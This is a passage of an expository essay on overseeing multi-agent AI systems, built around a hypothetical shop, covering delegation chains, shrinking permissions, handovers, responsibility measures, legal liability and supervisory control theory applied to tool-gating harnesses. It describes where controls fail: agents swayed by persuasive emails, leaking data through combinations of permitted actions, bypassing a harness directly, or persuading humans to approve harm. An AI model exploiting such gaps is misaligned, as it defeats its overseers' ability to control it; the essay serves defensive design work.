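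But every question takes up a supervisor's time, as in Garicano's model. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people who get too many requests begin to approve them by habit, so they want agents to ask more when stakes or uncertainty are high and otherwise to carry on without asking.

### Answering along a chain

A *delegation chain* is the sequence of parties through which a task and its permissions pass. If A delegates to B and B passes part of the work to C, A often can't monitor C directly, because A and C may have no agreement or B may not want A to know who its supplier is. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, B monitors C and sends A a cryptographically signed summary of how C did. A then needs to know only whether B is good at monitoring, which an outside body could certify.

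Accountability follows the same links. If B's subcontractor, C, makes a mistake that harms A, A holds B liable, and B can't escape by blaming C. B then tries to recover the loss from C. For long or critical tasks, the paper also recommends monitoring the work as it proceeds as well as checking the result, but warns that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it.

In the shop, the head of purchasing would read signed reports from ten first-line supervisors instead of the messages of 100 task agents. A signature shows who wrote a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true or complete. "Order placed, price below limit" could be accurate and still leave out the warehouse. The head of purchasing would have to check some of the original records to find out whether the reports have such omissions.

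In a very long chain, the person who made the original request can't reasonably audit the agent at the far end. Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and get new authority from a human. They also suggest that each agent put up a deposit and forfeit it if its work is bad. Deposits could work between separate firms, but all the money inside the shop belongs to the same owners, so a forfeited deposit would only move from one of their accounts to another. Stopping to ask a human is the only option there that would have much effect.

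### Permissions that can only shrink

*Bounded authority* is permission limited in advance by scope, tools, budget, time or reversibility. Many recent designs add the rule that an agent can pass on some or all of its authority but never more. Engineers call this *attenuation*.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives an exact version. A parent agent with grant *p* may create a child grant *c* only if *c* has the same purpose or a narrower one, and

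data(*c*) ⊆ data(*p*), operations(*c*) ⊆ operations(*p*), destinations(*c*) ⊆ destinations(*p*), depth(*c*) < depth(*p*).

The sign ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Depth is the number of times agents can still pass the grant on. In the paper's example, an orchestrator may read and summarize confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. It can create a formatting agent that may only reshape text and send it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses the grant before the formatting agent acts.

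*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the same rule to money and time. Suppose the head of purchasing may spend £100,000 on household goods this month. The head lets a first-line supervisor spend £30,000 on garden furniture by Friday, and the supervisor lets a buying agent spend £20,000 with one supplier by Friday noon. That is exactly enough for the 400 sets at £50 each.

Before the supplier's system accepts the order, it could check the delegation chain as *AgentCap* (2026) describes, starting with the buying agent and working back to the original grant. At each step, it verifies the delegator's signature and checks that the authority was narrowed and has not been withdrawn. The chain must be valid at the time of the check, even if it was valid an hour ago. If the head of purchasing has since cancelled the supervisor's permission, the buying agent's permission fails too.

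Somebody has to define when one permission is narrower than another. "Read customer case 123" is clearly narrower than "read all support records", but it is less clear whether a permission for garden furniture covers a patio heater. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires such an ordering of permissions for any form of attenuation.

Giving each agent a smaller budget than its supervisor's doesn't keep their combined spending within the supervisor's budget. The supervisor with £30,000 could give each of its ten buying agents a limit of £20,000, and together they could spend £200,000. AOS therefore requires that the budgets of agents working at the same time total no more than the supervisor has left, and that the accounting never lets two agents draw the same money. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that two agents can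 hold the same narrow permission when only one unit is left, and shrinking permissions can't settle which of them gets it.

Within a branch, the supervisor can keep the running total. Warehouse space is harder to track because all ten branches use it and no supervisor oversees them all. The branches would need a shared ledger, which is a piece of central governance, though it needn't direct anyone's work.

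When someone withdraws a permission, the change also takes time to reach every agent. AOS recommends short-lived permissions and live checks for risky actions. Bucci and Lu note that an agent may act just as someone revokes its authority, so the owners should decide beforehand whether an action already under way may finish. If a system can't check an agent's authority, for instance during a network failure, they want it to refuse the action.

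These designs are all recent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing authority at every step as an intuition that a few early sources share, not yet a settled consensus.

### Limits in code, and what they miss

A program that rejects payments over £20,000 is a more reliable limit on the buying agent than an instruction from its owners, because the program doesn't read the supplier's emails. The agent's language model does, and a persuasive email might lead it to overspend. It might also misread the instruction.

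*Mozi*, the drug-discovery system, uses code of this sort to decide which tools each worker gets. In its strict mode, meant for real use, a worker that searches the literature can't run the compute-heavy simulations of how molecules fit a protein. In its permissive mode, meant for debugging, every worker gets every tool, so the protection depends on someone remembering to switch back to strict mode.

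Filtering by tool is also fairly coarse. A worker with the ordering tool may be able to order anything. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to cover particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. They criticize the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, because it grants either full use of a tool or none.

Even a very precise limit on an agent's authority does not limit the effects of its actions. The order for 400 sets cost £20,000 and went to the right supplier before noon on Friday. It broke no rule, because none of the permissions covered the warehouse. An agent can also cause harm through other agents. The wrong stock figure that set off 50 orders for the same chairs could have come from a counting agent that is only allowed to write one number into a shared record.

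Permissible actions can be harmful in combination too. One agent might have good reasons both to read customers' addresses and to send emails, and leak the addresses by doing the two in turn. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), established standards for delegated access record who acted for whom, but they don't restrict combinations of permitted operations or take account of what the agent has already done. (Limits can also hold in every branch and fail when the branches run together, which is a subject for the next section.)

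To limit effects, the owners would have to cap the quantities they care about, such as the number of sets in the warehouse or the money leaving the shop in a day. A program would then check each action against the current totals. This covers only effects that somebody thought of and can measure.

### Handing over at a border

Where two supervisors' areas meet, each may think that the other is dealing with a problem, or both may deal with it. Air traffic controllers face a particularly hard form of this because each looks after one sector of airspace, and planes fly from one sector into the next without stopping. Normally the first controller offers the plane to the second, and the pilot changes to the second controller's radio frequency only after the second accepts. Until the plane crosses the boundary, the second controller generally needs the first one's consent to turn it.

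Radio contact and the authority to give orders can thus pass at different moments, and the two sides need to agree on those moments beforehand. Neither controller commands the other. They can have a plane circle while they sort things out, but they can't stop it in midair, and a plane near the boundary can endanger traffic on both sides.

In the shop, an equivalent gap can arise while a lorry is on its way from the supplier. Purchasing may consider its job finished when the supplier confirms the order, while delivery thinks its job begins when the lorry reaches the gate. If the lorry breaks down in between, nobody looks for it. An overlap can arise just as easily if both branches notice that the furniture is late and each orders replacements, leaving the shop with 1,200 sets.

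The air traffic procedure suggests that purchasing should keep the duty until delivery explicitly accepts it, and that delivery should be able to refuse while there is still time to send the lorry elsewhere. The offer also has to include any conditions attached to the duty. Bucci and Lu observe that when authority moves between systems, its conditions are often passed on incompletely, and that organizations may interpret the same condition differently. If purchasing promised the supplier that the lorry would be unloaded within two hours, delivery needs to know this before it accepts.

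Messages can get lost as well. If delivery accepts the lorry but its acceptance never arrives, both branches will believe they have the duty. Confirming the acceptance doesn't fully solve this, because the confirmation can get lost too. The owners can at least choose whether to risk an overlap, where both branches hold a power, or a gap, where neither does. An overlap is better for the power to stop something dangerous, since two branches stopping the same lorry does little harm. A gap is usually better for the power to spend, because a late order costs less than a duplicate one.

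If neither branch will accept a lorry, the system needs a further rule that either lets the two bargain over it or has a human decide. Without one, purchasing would keep the duty indefinitely, and delivery could refuse every awkward load.

### Measuring who contributed

Finding out who caused an outcome is difficult when several parties could each have prevented it, or when none could have done so alone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a measure for such cases. Their starting point is counterfactual. An action plainly caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If the outcome would have occurred anyway, they look for the smallest number *k* of other facts that one would have to change before it depended on the action. The degree of responsibility is then

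1/(*k* + 1),

or 0 if the action is no cause at all.

Suppose large orders in the shop need approval from two of three supervisors, and all three approve the furniture. The order didn't depend on the first supervisor, because the other two approvals would have been enough. If the second had refused, however, the order would have needed approval from both the first and the third. It takes one change to make the first supervisor's approval necessary, so *k* = 1 and that supervisor's degree of responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the other two supervisors each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

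If everyone on a panel of *n* approves and *m* approvals are enough, *k* is *n* − *m*. The table compares a few cases, the last of which is Chockler and Halpern's example of an election that ends 11–0.

| Approvals needed | Approvals given | *k* | Responsibility of each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 10 | 10 | 8 | 1/9 |
| 6 of 11 | 11 | 5 | 1/6 |

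These numbers add up to 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the third, so the owners couldn't use them directly as shares of a bill. But they show how a large panel dilutes responsibility when few approvals are needed. Requiring everyone's approval avoids this. So does letting any supervisor stop an order, because then each one who failed to stop it could have prevented the damage alone.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, to account for what people knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that what somebody should have known may matter more than what they did know. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, so their measures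 don't determine who acted wrongly.

They also need a correct account of what depended on what. If all three supervisors ran on the same language model and shared a blind spot, each would still get 1/2. The blind spot would get 1, assuming none of them would have approved without it. An inquiry that looked only at the three approvals would miss the main cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for how normal events are, since this affects what people identify as a cause.

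### Finding the agent that went wrong

The owners would start with a log but no agreed account of what depended on what. Researchers have been testing whether software can read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and the step at fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the faulty step as the earliest one whose error made the system fail. *Step accuracy* is how often a method finds that step, and *agent accuracy* is how often it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

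The test sets used to be small. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one with 184 failed runs from two agent systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Much of the recent work uses a benchmark called Who&When. In *StepFinder*, Zhu (2026) reports finding the faulty step in this benchmark more often than methods that have a language model read the log, and taking 79% less time than the fastest of them. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported that its method, which models how errors spread, had the best step accuracy in its comparison on both parts of the benchmark. However, the method was worse at naming the agent at fault on some of the longer logs.

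Every method in that comparison was much worse at finding the right step than the right agent. Some of the difference arises because a run usually has more steps than agents. In a run with four equally active agents and 50 steps, a random guess names the right agent a quarter of the time and the right step one time in 50. The shop's purchasing branch has 111 members, so high accuracy in finding the right agent on a small team may not carry over to it.

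A much larger set, Who&When Pro, avoids disputes about fault because the culprit in every failure is known. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed, which gave 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. Every failure therefore has a single decisive error, whose degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense is 1. The order that all three supervisors approved has no such error, because correcting any one approval would have changed nothing. A method that always names one agent would still name one of the supervisors, and the owners might replace that supervisor and keep the other two.

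### Whom the law holds answerable

Customers and suppliers don't have to work out which agent went wrong before they complain to the shop. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case along with *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court allowed a claim that a company supplying AI to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Both the firm that uses agents and the firm that builds or supplies them may therefore face claims. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

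If one company owns the whole shop, a customer whose furniture never arrives can probably hold that company to its contract, and the dispute between purchasing and delivery is an internal matter. Responsibility is harder to settle if the branches belong to different firms. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to do so. They want a public registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person. They leave open whether whoever deploys agents should be liable even without fault, and whether that liability should extend to the person behind an orchestrator that directs a whole swarm.

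The European Union's AI Act gives duties to *providers*, who supply an AI system, and *deployers*, who use one under their own authority. Article 14 requires natural persons, meaning humans and not companies or programs, to oversee high-risk AI systems. The start date for the high-risk duties has moved to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

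Most of the shop would probably fall outside Article 14. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The list doesn't include selling garden furniture, but it does include employment, so an agent that screened applicants for warehouse jobs could well count. If the owners gave that job to a general-purpose agent, they might legally become its provider and take on heavier duties. The original provider would then have to help them comply, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits agents, partly because it assumes that lawmakers can divide responsibility among clearly separate roles.

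Gaube and colleagues argue that human overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have enough control to take it. They suggest dividing oversight among people who correct individual outputs as they appear, people who look for patterns over weeks and change the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. For the screening agent, a recruiter might review individual rejections, an engineer might check each month whether the agent turns away too many older applicants, and a compliance officer would need the power to switch it off.

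## When separately sound supervisors work together

Even if every branch of the shop passed a separate test, the branches might not be safe together, because a supervisor's limits may work only as long as nobody else uses the same space, money or vans. Since the 1980s, control engineers have studied when several supervisors can share one system, mostly for machines with a known list of possible steps. Their results explain quite precisely what can go wrong in a shop like this one, but they only partly apply to language-model agents.

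### Two failures in a small warehouse

Suppose the shop has a second warehouse, which holds 100 units. Purchasing keeps new stock there, and delivery keeps packed parcels waiting for vans. Each branch's supervisor enforces the same sensible rule that its branch may never commit more than 100 units of space. On Monday, purchasing commits 60 units to a shipment of lamps, and delivery commits 60 to parcels. Both branches have obeyed the rule, but together they have committed 120 units of space in a warehouse that holds 100.

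The owners respond by adding a shared ledger that rejects any reservation that would take the total above 100 units. On Tuesday each branch again needs 60 units and reserves them in blocks of ten as its agents confirm parts of the job. Each supervisor forbids its agents to release space before a job is finished, because half a shipment is of little use. Once each branch has reserved 50 units, no space is left, and neither job can finish because each branch is waiting for the other to release ten units.

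Engineers distinguish safety failures, in which something happens that should never happen, from progress failures, in which nothing forbidden happens but the work can no longer finish. A system can have either kind without the other.

### What a supervisor can forbid

The standard theory comes from Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, who surveyed it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They describe a system by its events, such as "machine breaks down" or "agent places order", and ignore the exact times. A run is a list of events in the order they occur. Let *L* be the set of runs that can physically happen, including unfinished ones, and *K* the set of runs the owners want to allow.

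Events that a supervisor can prevent are called controllable. Others, such as breakdowns and lost messages, are uncontrollable. Based on the run so far, a supervisor forbids some of the controllable events that could come next. The system then does one of the things that remain, since a supervisor can only remove options and can't make anything happen.

A supervisor can hold the system to *K* only if no uncontrollable event can push the system out of it. Write pre(*K*) for all runs in *K* together with all their beginnings, and Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events. Then *K* is *controllable* if

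pre(*K*)Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ pre(*K*).

The left side contains every permitted run with one uncontrollable event added at the end, provided the longer run can really happen (∩ means "and also in"). The condition requires every such run to be permitted too.

*Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) gives an example close to the shop's business. An agent has to take an express shipment, which must never be late, from a warehouse to a café. One of the roads leads to a place where bad weather or roadworks may delay the shipment, and no supervisor can prevent either. The supervisor therefore has to forbid the road before the agent takes it, because it has nothing useful left to forbid once the shipment reaches that place.

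The rule "never more than 100 units in the warehouse" fails the test for the same reason. While 120 units are on the road and the building is empty, the shop is obeying the rule, but the lorries will arrive whatever the supervisors do. The owners can repair the rule by counting units on the road as well as units in the building, so that a supervisor has to refuse the order itself. Ramadge and Wonham prove that such a repair always exists in a best form: every *K* contains a largest controllable part, which removes no more freedom than necessary. (For some very strict rules that part is empty, and then no supervisor can enforce the rule at all.)

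They also show how to compute it. In their best-known example, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, and one of the cat's doors can't be shut. The computed supervisor keeps the animals apart while always leaving them a way back to their starting rooms. When one animal goes out, the supervisor shuts the other in.

When two supervisors run together, an event can happen only if both allow it, so the runs that remain possible are exactly those that each supervisor would have allowed by itself. Adding a supervisor can therefore never break a safety rule that another one enforces, even if different people designed the two supervisors. Both rules held in Monday's failure, since neither branch committed more than 100 units. The rule that failed applied to the two branches together, and nobody had given it to either supervisor.

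The guarantee depends on supervisors only forbidding events, but the shop's supervisors may also correct and reassign work. If delivery's supervisor moved a load of parcels onto purchasing's shelves, it would add an event that purchasing's supervisor had no chance to forbid.

### When each supervisor sees only part

Giving both supervisors the joint rule wouldn't have been enough to prevent Monday's failure. Suppose each knows that the total must stay within 100 but sees only its own branch's commitments. Purchasing commits 60, and then delivery's agent asks for 60. Delivery's supervisor has seen no commitments that day, so it can't distinguish this case from one where purchasing has committed nothing and the request is fine. It therefore has no way to know that it should refuse.

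*Co-observability* is the condition that this never happens. For every event that must be forbidden, some supervisor able to forbid it can tell from its own observations that it must. Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, give the definition in symbols. Let *P*ᵢ(*s*) be the part of a run *s* that supervisor *i* can see. Whenever *s* is in pre(*K*) and a controllable event *a* could follow it but would lead out of pre(*K*), there must be a supervisor *i* that can forbid *a* and for which

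no *s*′ in pre(*K*) with *P*ᵢ(*s*′) = *P*ᵢ(*s*) has *s*′*a* in pre(*K*).

In other words, *a* would be wrong after every permitted run that looks the same to that supervisor. On Monday, *s* is "purchasing commits 60", *a* is "delivery commits 60", and *s*′ is the empty run. Delivery's supervisor can't tell *s* from *s*′, and *a* is permitted after *s*′, so the condition fails. Letting purchasing's supervisor veto delivery's commitments wouldn't always help either, because if delivery had committed its 60 first, purchasing's supervisor wouldn't have known about it.

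Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, studied how to enforce rules that cover a whole system using only local controllers. Their theorem is the basic result for several supervisors. In the version that Rohloff and Lafortune (2003) give in *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control*, a team of supervisors that produces exactly the behaviour *K* and never gets stuck exists if and only if *K* is controllable and co-observable and meets a technical condition on which runs count as finished. So if the owners insist on using the full 100 units in any proportion, and each supervisor sees only its own branch, no design of the supervisors will work.

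The owners can share more information or ask for less. Komenda and Masopust share more by having supervisors report selected events to each other. They choose the events so that co-observability is certain as long as the supervisors don't block one another. They illustrate the need with road traffic. If a tunnel is blocked, the supervisors of all the streets leading to it have to close them, including supervisors that see no problem on their own streets.

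One way to ask for less is to set fixed quotas. If purchasing may hold 60 units and delivery 40, each supervisor can enforce its own quota without knowing anything about the other branch. A split of 40 and 60 works equally well. But the owners can't allow both splits at once, because purchasing could then follow the first and delivery the second, and the total would again reach 120. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) notes that co-observability "is not closed under set union", so in general there is no largest solution. The paper proposes a stricter condition that does have one, but that condition rules out some arrangements that would have worked.

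This seems to me the most important difference between one supervisor with a full view and several with partial ones. A single supervisor has one best solution, which an engineer can compute, but purchasing and delivery have many, none of which contains all the others. Each branch will prefer a different one, so the choice is open to bargaining.

### Getting stuck together

To deal with Tuesday's failure, the theory has to define finished work. Ramadge and Wonham mark certain states as complete, for example "both jobs done and all space returned". A system is *nonblocking* if it can reach a complete state from every state it can get into.

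Each of the two supervisors in the warehouse is nonblocking by itself. Suppose only purchasing's supervisor is running, and each branch has 50 units. Purchasing may not return space at this point, but delivery can return a block. Purchasing can then take that block, finish its job and return all 60 units, after which delivery can finish too. The same holds with the branches swapped. With both supervisors running, neither branch may return any space, so the system is stuck.

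Two supervisors are *nonconflicting* if this can't happen. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the sets of completed runs that each supervisor allows, the condition is

pre(*K*₁ ∩ *K*₂) = pre(*K*₁) ∩ pre(*K*₂).

If each supervisor allows some way to complete a partial run, there must be a way to complete it that both allow. Tuesday's partial run, "each branch reserves 50", fails this condition. Each supervisor allows some way to finish from there, but every way of finishing breaks one supervisor's rule or the other's. Ramadge and Wonham prove that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together exactly when they meet this condition. Safety therefore survives when supervisors from different designers run together, but progress needs a separate check of both supervisors together.

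One extra rule in the ledger can prevent the standstill. Since the branches reserve in blocks of ten and each needs 60, they get stuck only when each has 50. So if one branch has 50 units and the other has 40, the ledger must give the last ten to the branch with 50. That branch can then finish and return its space, which lets the other proceed. Delivery's supervisor couldn't apply this rule if it saw only its own 40 units. Preventing a standstill, like preventing an overflow, requires information about the other branch.

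*Distributed controller synthesis for deadlock avoidance* (Gimbert, Mascle and colleagues, 2022) examines what controllers can achieve when each knows only its own past actions. Their processes share locks that only one process can hold at a time, just as only one branch can use a loading bay or a forklift at a time. In the classic example, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If two philosophers both take the left fork first, each can end up holding one fork and waiting for the other. So giving every branch the same rule does not by itself prevent deadlock. Requiring all branches to take the loading bay before the forklift would help, because the branch holding the bay would then never be waiting for a branch that needs it.

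A controller could also prevent every standstill by never letting its process start. Gimbert and colleagues therefore pay special attention to strategies under which no process blocks when it runs alone. The owners should likewise be suspicious of a supervisor with a perfect safety record if its branch has stopped ordering.

### What no program can decide

Some versions of the question "Do suitable supervisors exist for this shop?" are *undecidable*, which means that no program can answer correctly, in finite time, for every shop. The question may still be easy to answer for particular shops.

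Rohloff and Lafortune show when a program can determine whether suitable supervisors exist for a system with a finite number of states. The owners may know exactly what behaviour they want, but more often they will accept anything within a range, such as "at least the standing orders must remain possible, and at most 100 units may be committed". They may also require that the system never gets stuck. The table gives the result for each case.

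| What the owners want | One supervisor | Two or more with partial views |
|---|---|---|
| An exact behaviour, never stuck | Decidable | Decidable |
| Anything within a range, may get stuck | Decidable | Decidable |
| Anything within a range, never stuck | Decidable, at least if they set only an upper limit | Undecidable |

Unfortunately the undecidable case is also the most natural description of what the owners of a shop would want. Rohloff and Lafortune describe two separate proofs, both of which already work for two supervisors. (Undecidability of this kind is also the subject of Thistle's *Undecidability in decentralized supervision* (2005).)

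Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved a related result about observation alone. Suppose two observers each see some of the events in a run, and somebody later collects both of their records. The problem is to decide whether the combined records always show if the run was permitted. A program can decide this for any finite system with one observer, but the problem is undecidable with two or more. Tripakis uses this result to prove that a control problem is also undecidable.

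The difficulty arises because each record shows the order of its own events but not how they were ordered relative to events in the other. Purchasing and delivery might each record "reserve, release". From these records alone, the warehouse could have been overfull for an hour, or the branches could have used it one after the other. If the owners had every event entered in one log as it happened, the log would serve as a single observer, and the question would be decidable again. A common log is a simple remedy, but it doesn't remove every difficulty, because supervisors need to know about an event before they act. *On Solvability of a Decentralized Supervisory Control Problem With Communication* (2009) shows that a general form of the control problem remains undecidable when supervisors can communicate, in a model that includes delays.

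Coordinating supervisors can be an undecidable problem even when they communicate very little. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) considers two agents that each send a single bit to a fusion centre with no memory, which answers "yes" if the bits differ and "no" if they are the same. Yin proves that no program can decide in every case whether the agents can choose their bits so that the answer is always right. Such a program could also solve the Thue word problem, an undecidable problem about whether a list of replacement rules can turn one string of symbols into another.

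No sensible shop would approve an order only when its supervisors disagreed. A program can decide the question for the two natural rules, "stop if anyone objects" and "go ahead if anyone approves". Yin attributes the difference to these rules being monotone, meaning that another approval never turns a yes into a no. Letting any supervisor stop an action therefore has an advantage besides catching more bad orders. A more intricate voting scheme might look fairer but leave the owners unable to tell whether any set of supervisors could make it work.

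Gimbert and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether local controllers exist that prevent deadlock, even for three processes and four locks in total. The problem becomes decidable if each process uses at most two locks, however many the system has, or if every process releases its locks in the reverse of the order in which it took them. In the first case, a fast method exists if, in addition, no controller blocks its own process and a process that asks for a lock does nothing else until it gets it. In the second, no method can be fast on all instances. According to Miao, Komenda and colleagues, in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, two conditions that engineers use for layered or modular supervision with partial views are also undecidable.

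The owners can still check a particular set of supervisors that has already been designed. This check is decidable, but it can be slow. If each of the ten branches can be in 20 states, the shop as a whole can be in 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Rohloff and Lafortune report that checking whether supervisors together exclude all bad runs is PSPACE-complete. Every known method for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the number of supervisors. For a fixed number of supervisors, the time grows only moderately with the size of the system.

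It is much easier to check that the supervisors together still permit everything the shop needs than to check that they exclude something. An engineer can check what they permit by examining them one at a time, because a run is possible if each of them permits it. The engineer may have to consider them all at once to check what they exclude, because one supervisor is enough to exclude a run and it can be a different one for each run.

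### Contracts between branches

*Assume-guarantee contracts* are a practical way to avoid examining the whole system at once. For each component, designers write down what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as that assumption holds. They then check that each component meets its contract and, separately, that the contracts fit together. In Monday's failure, each supervisor relied on the unstated assumption that nobody else was using the warehouse, and writing it down would have exposed it immediately. Contracts for the two branches might look like this.

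| Branch | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Delivery never commits more than 40 units | Never commits more than 60 units |
| Delivery | Purchasing never commits more than 60 units | Never commits more than 40 units |

Each branch guarantees what the other assumes, and 60 plus 40 is 100. An engineer who works on purchasing now needs to know only what delivery guarantees. If all ten branches had such contracts, checking each branch's 20 states separately and then comparing the contracts could replace a search through 10 trillion combinations.

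The reasoning is sound for limits like these, though it looks circular because each branch keeps its promise on condition that the other does. At the start, neither has committed anything, so both are within their limits. If both have stayed within their limits so far, each will do so at its next step, so neither can be the first to break its promise.

Promises to do something eventually are different. If purchasing promises to release space once delivery has done so, and delivery promises the same in return, both can keep their word forever without releasing anything, which would reproduce Tuesday's standstill. One of them has to make a promise that doesn't depend on what the other does. For example, purchasing could promise to release its space if it hasn't obtained all 60 units within two hours. It is better if only one of them makes this promise, because if both did, they could keep releasing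 their space at the same moment and trying again all day.

Contracts waste some capacity. Delivery would have to split its 60 parcels into two loads even on a day when purchasing was using only ten units. The owners could choose smaller guarantees and leave a shared reserve, but the branches would need the ledger again to manage it. Contracts also fail if conditions change. If a leaking roof reduces the warehouse to 80 units, both branches can honour their contracts and still overfill it, so the contracts should list the building's size as an assumption, and somebody has to check it.

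A contract also helps the owners investigate an accident. If delivery committed 55 units while purchasing had 50, delivery broke its guarantee even though its assumption held, so the owners know to start with delivery. This is simpler than working out the causes from a log, but it works only for accidents that involve a quantity in the contract.

### Language-model agents

The theorems require a list of possible events, knowledge of which ones a supervisor can prevent, and a model of the orders in which they can occur. A language model can write any text, so its possible outputs are too many to list. But an agent affects the warehouse only through tools, and a program can record each tool call as one of a limited number of events, such as "reserve ten units".

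*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies Ramadge and Wonham's theory at this point. The language model only proposes tool calls, and a proposal takes effect if it passes four checks. An interface has to recognize it as a known action, a validator has to accept its details, the resources it needs have to be available, and a supervisor has to permit the state it would lead to. Gu and Zhu track resources with a Petri net, a model in which actions consume and produce *marks*. Each approval and each unit of budget is a mark.

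For the warehouse, the net would start with 100 marks. Reserving a unit would remove one, and releasing it would put one back. Once the marks ran out, the harness would refuse further reservations, however persuasive the request. Using up marks also prevents an agent from using the same approval twice, which a simple "approved" flag would allow. If the mark carries a fingerprint of the approved item, an approval for lamps can't be used for patio heaters.

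Gu and Zhu point out that such a counter enforces a limit but doesn't guarantee that work can finish, since the budget may run out first, as it did on Tuesday. Their method for computing the supervisor therefore removes every state from which the task can't be completed, then every state from which an uncontrollable event could lead to a removed or forbidden one, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Applied to the warehouse, it would automatically derive the rule about the last ten units.

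The main example is an agent that releases new software. After a release has begun, an incident may lead to a freeze on all releases, and no supervisor can prevent incidents. The calculation shows that a safe release is possible only if the supervisor can still refuse a step after the rollout has started, so the rollout is split into two phases. The shop could do the same by having suppliers wait for a second confirmation before they dispatch. The supervisor could then refuse that confirmation if the roof leaked in the meantime.

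A proof about the net applies to the real system only if the net starts with the right marks, every real step matches the step that the net records, the list of forbidden states covers everything unsafe, and nothing bypasses the harness. Gu and Zhu show how a system can fail if any of these four assumptions is false. For instance, the interface might treat a call that deletes the live database as one that deletes a test copy, or an agent might reach the release service directly from a command line. They consider the interface the part most prone to error. Events from outside also have to reach the harness before it admits the next action, and an incident that nobody reports can't trigger an alarm.

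The guarantee covers which actions happen, in what order and how often, but not their content. An agent could still put a secret into a permitted message or persuade a human to approve something harmful. The validator is supposed to catch bad content, but Gu and Zhu don't analyse it. Much of the shop's supervision has the same limit. For example, a counter can stop the 101st unit but can't detect a misleading reply about a refund.

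Language-model agents also react to refusals, unlike the machines in the classical theory. An agent that gets an error message may propose the same thing again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu prove that the supervisor that forbids as little as possible can cause arbitrarily more of these calls than a stricter one that is equally safe. In the software example, the agent may ask to deploy too early once the tests are done. If the probability of this is above 43/60 (about 72%), it is more efficient to make the agent run the security scan before the tests. Minimal interference is therefore a less obvious goal for the owners than the older theory suggests.

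The harness can handle several agents, but it has to process their requests one at a time against a single record. In effect, this makes co-observability easy because one component sees everything relevant. The ten peers could share a harness for warehouse space, money and other things that a program can count, but they would need another way to decide who should get the space.

When a system is hard to reduce to a list of events, a simulation can replace a proof. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) lets a language model suggest settings for a simulated distillation column, a device that separates liquids by boiling them. Before the system adopts a suggestion, a program runs a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead and checks nine constraints. This catches settings that look reasonable now but cause trouble a few cycles later. The shop could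 similarly simulate next week's warehouse before accepting a large order. The check can miss problems that the simulation omits or gets wrong, and those that arise after the simulated period. For example, a simulation of purchasing alone would have approved both of Monday's commitments.

In both designs, ordinary code makes the final decision and the language model only makes suggestions. The reason is theoretical as well as practical. A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense is a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same observations, whereas a language model may allow an order in the morning and forbid an identical one in the afternoon. If the heads of purchasing and delivery are language models, the theorems apply to the ledger and the limits around them, but hardly to the heads. No space is freed until a program records the release, even if delivery has sent a message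 that it will be "out of the warehouse by noon."

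## How peer supervisors negotiate

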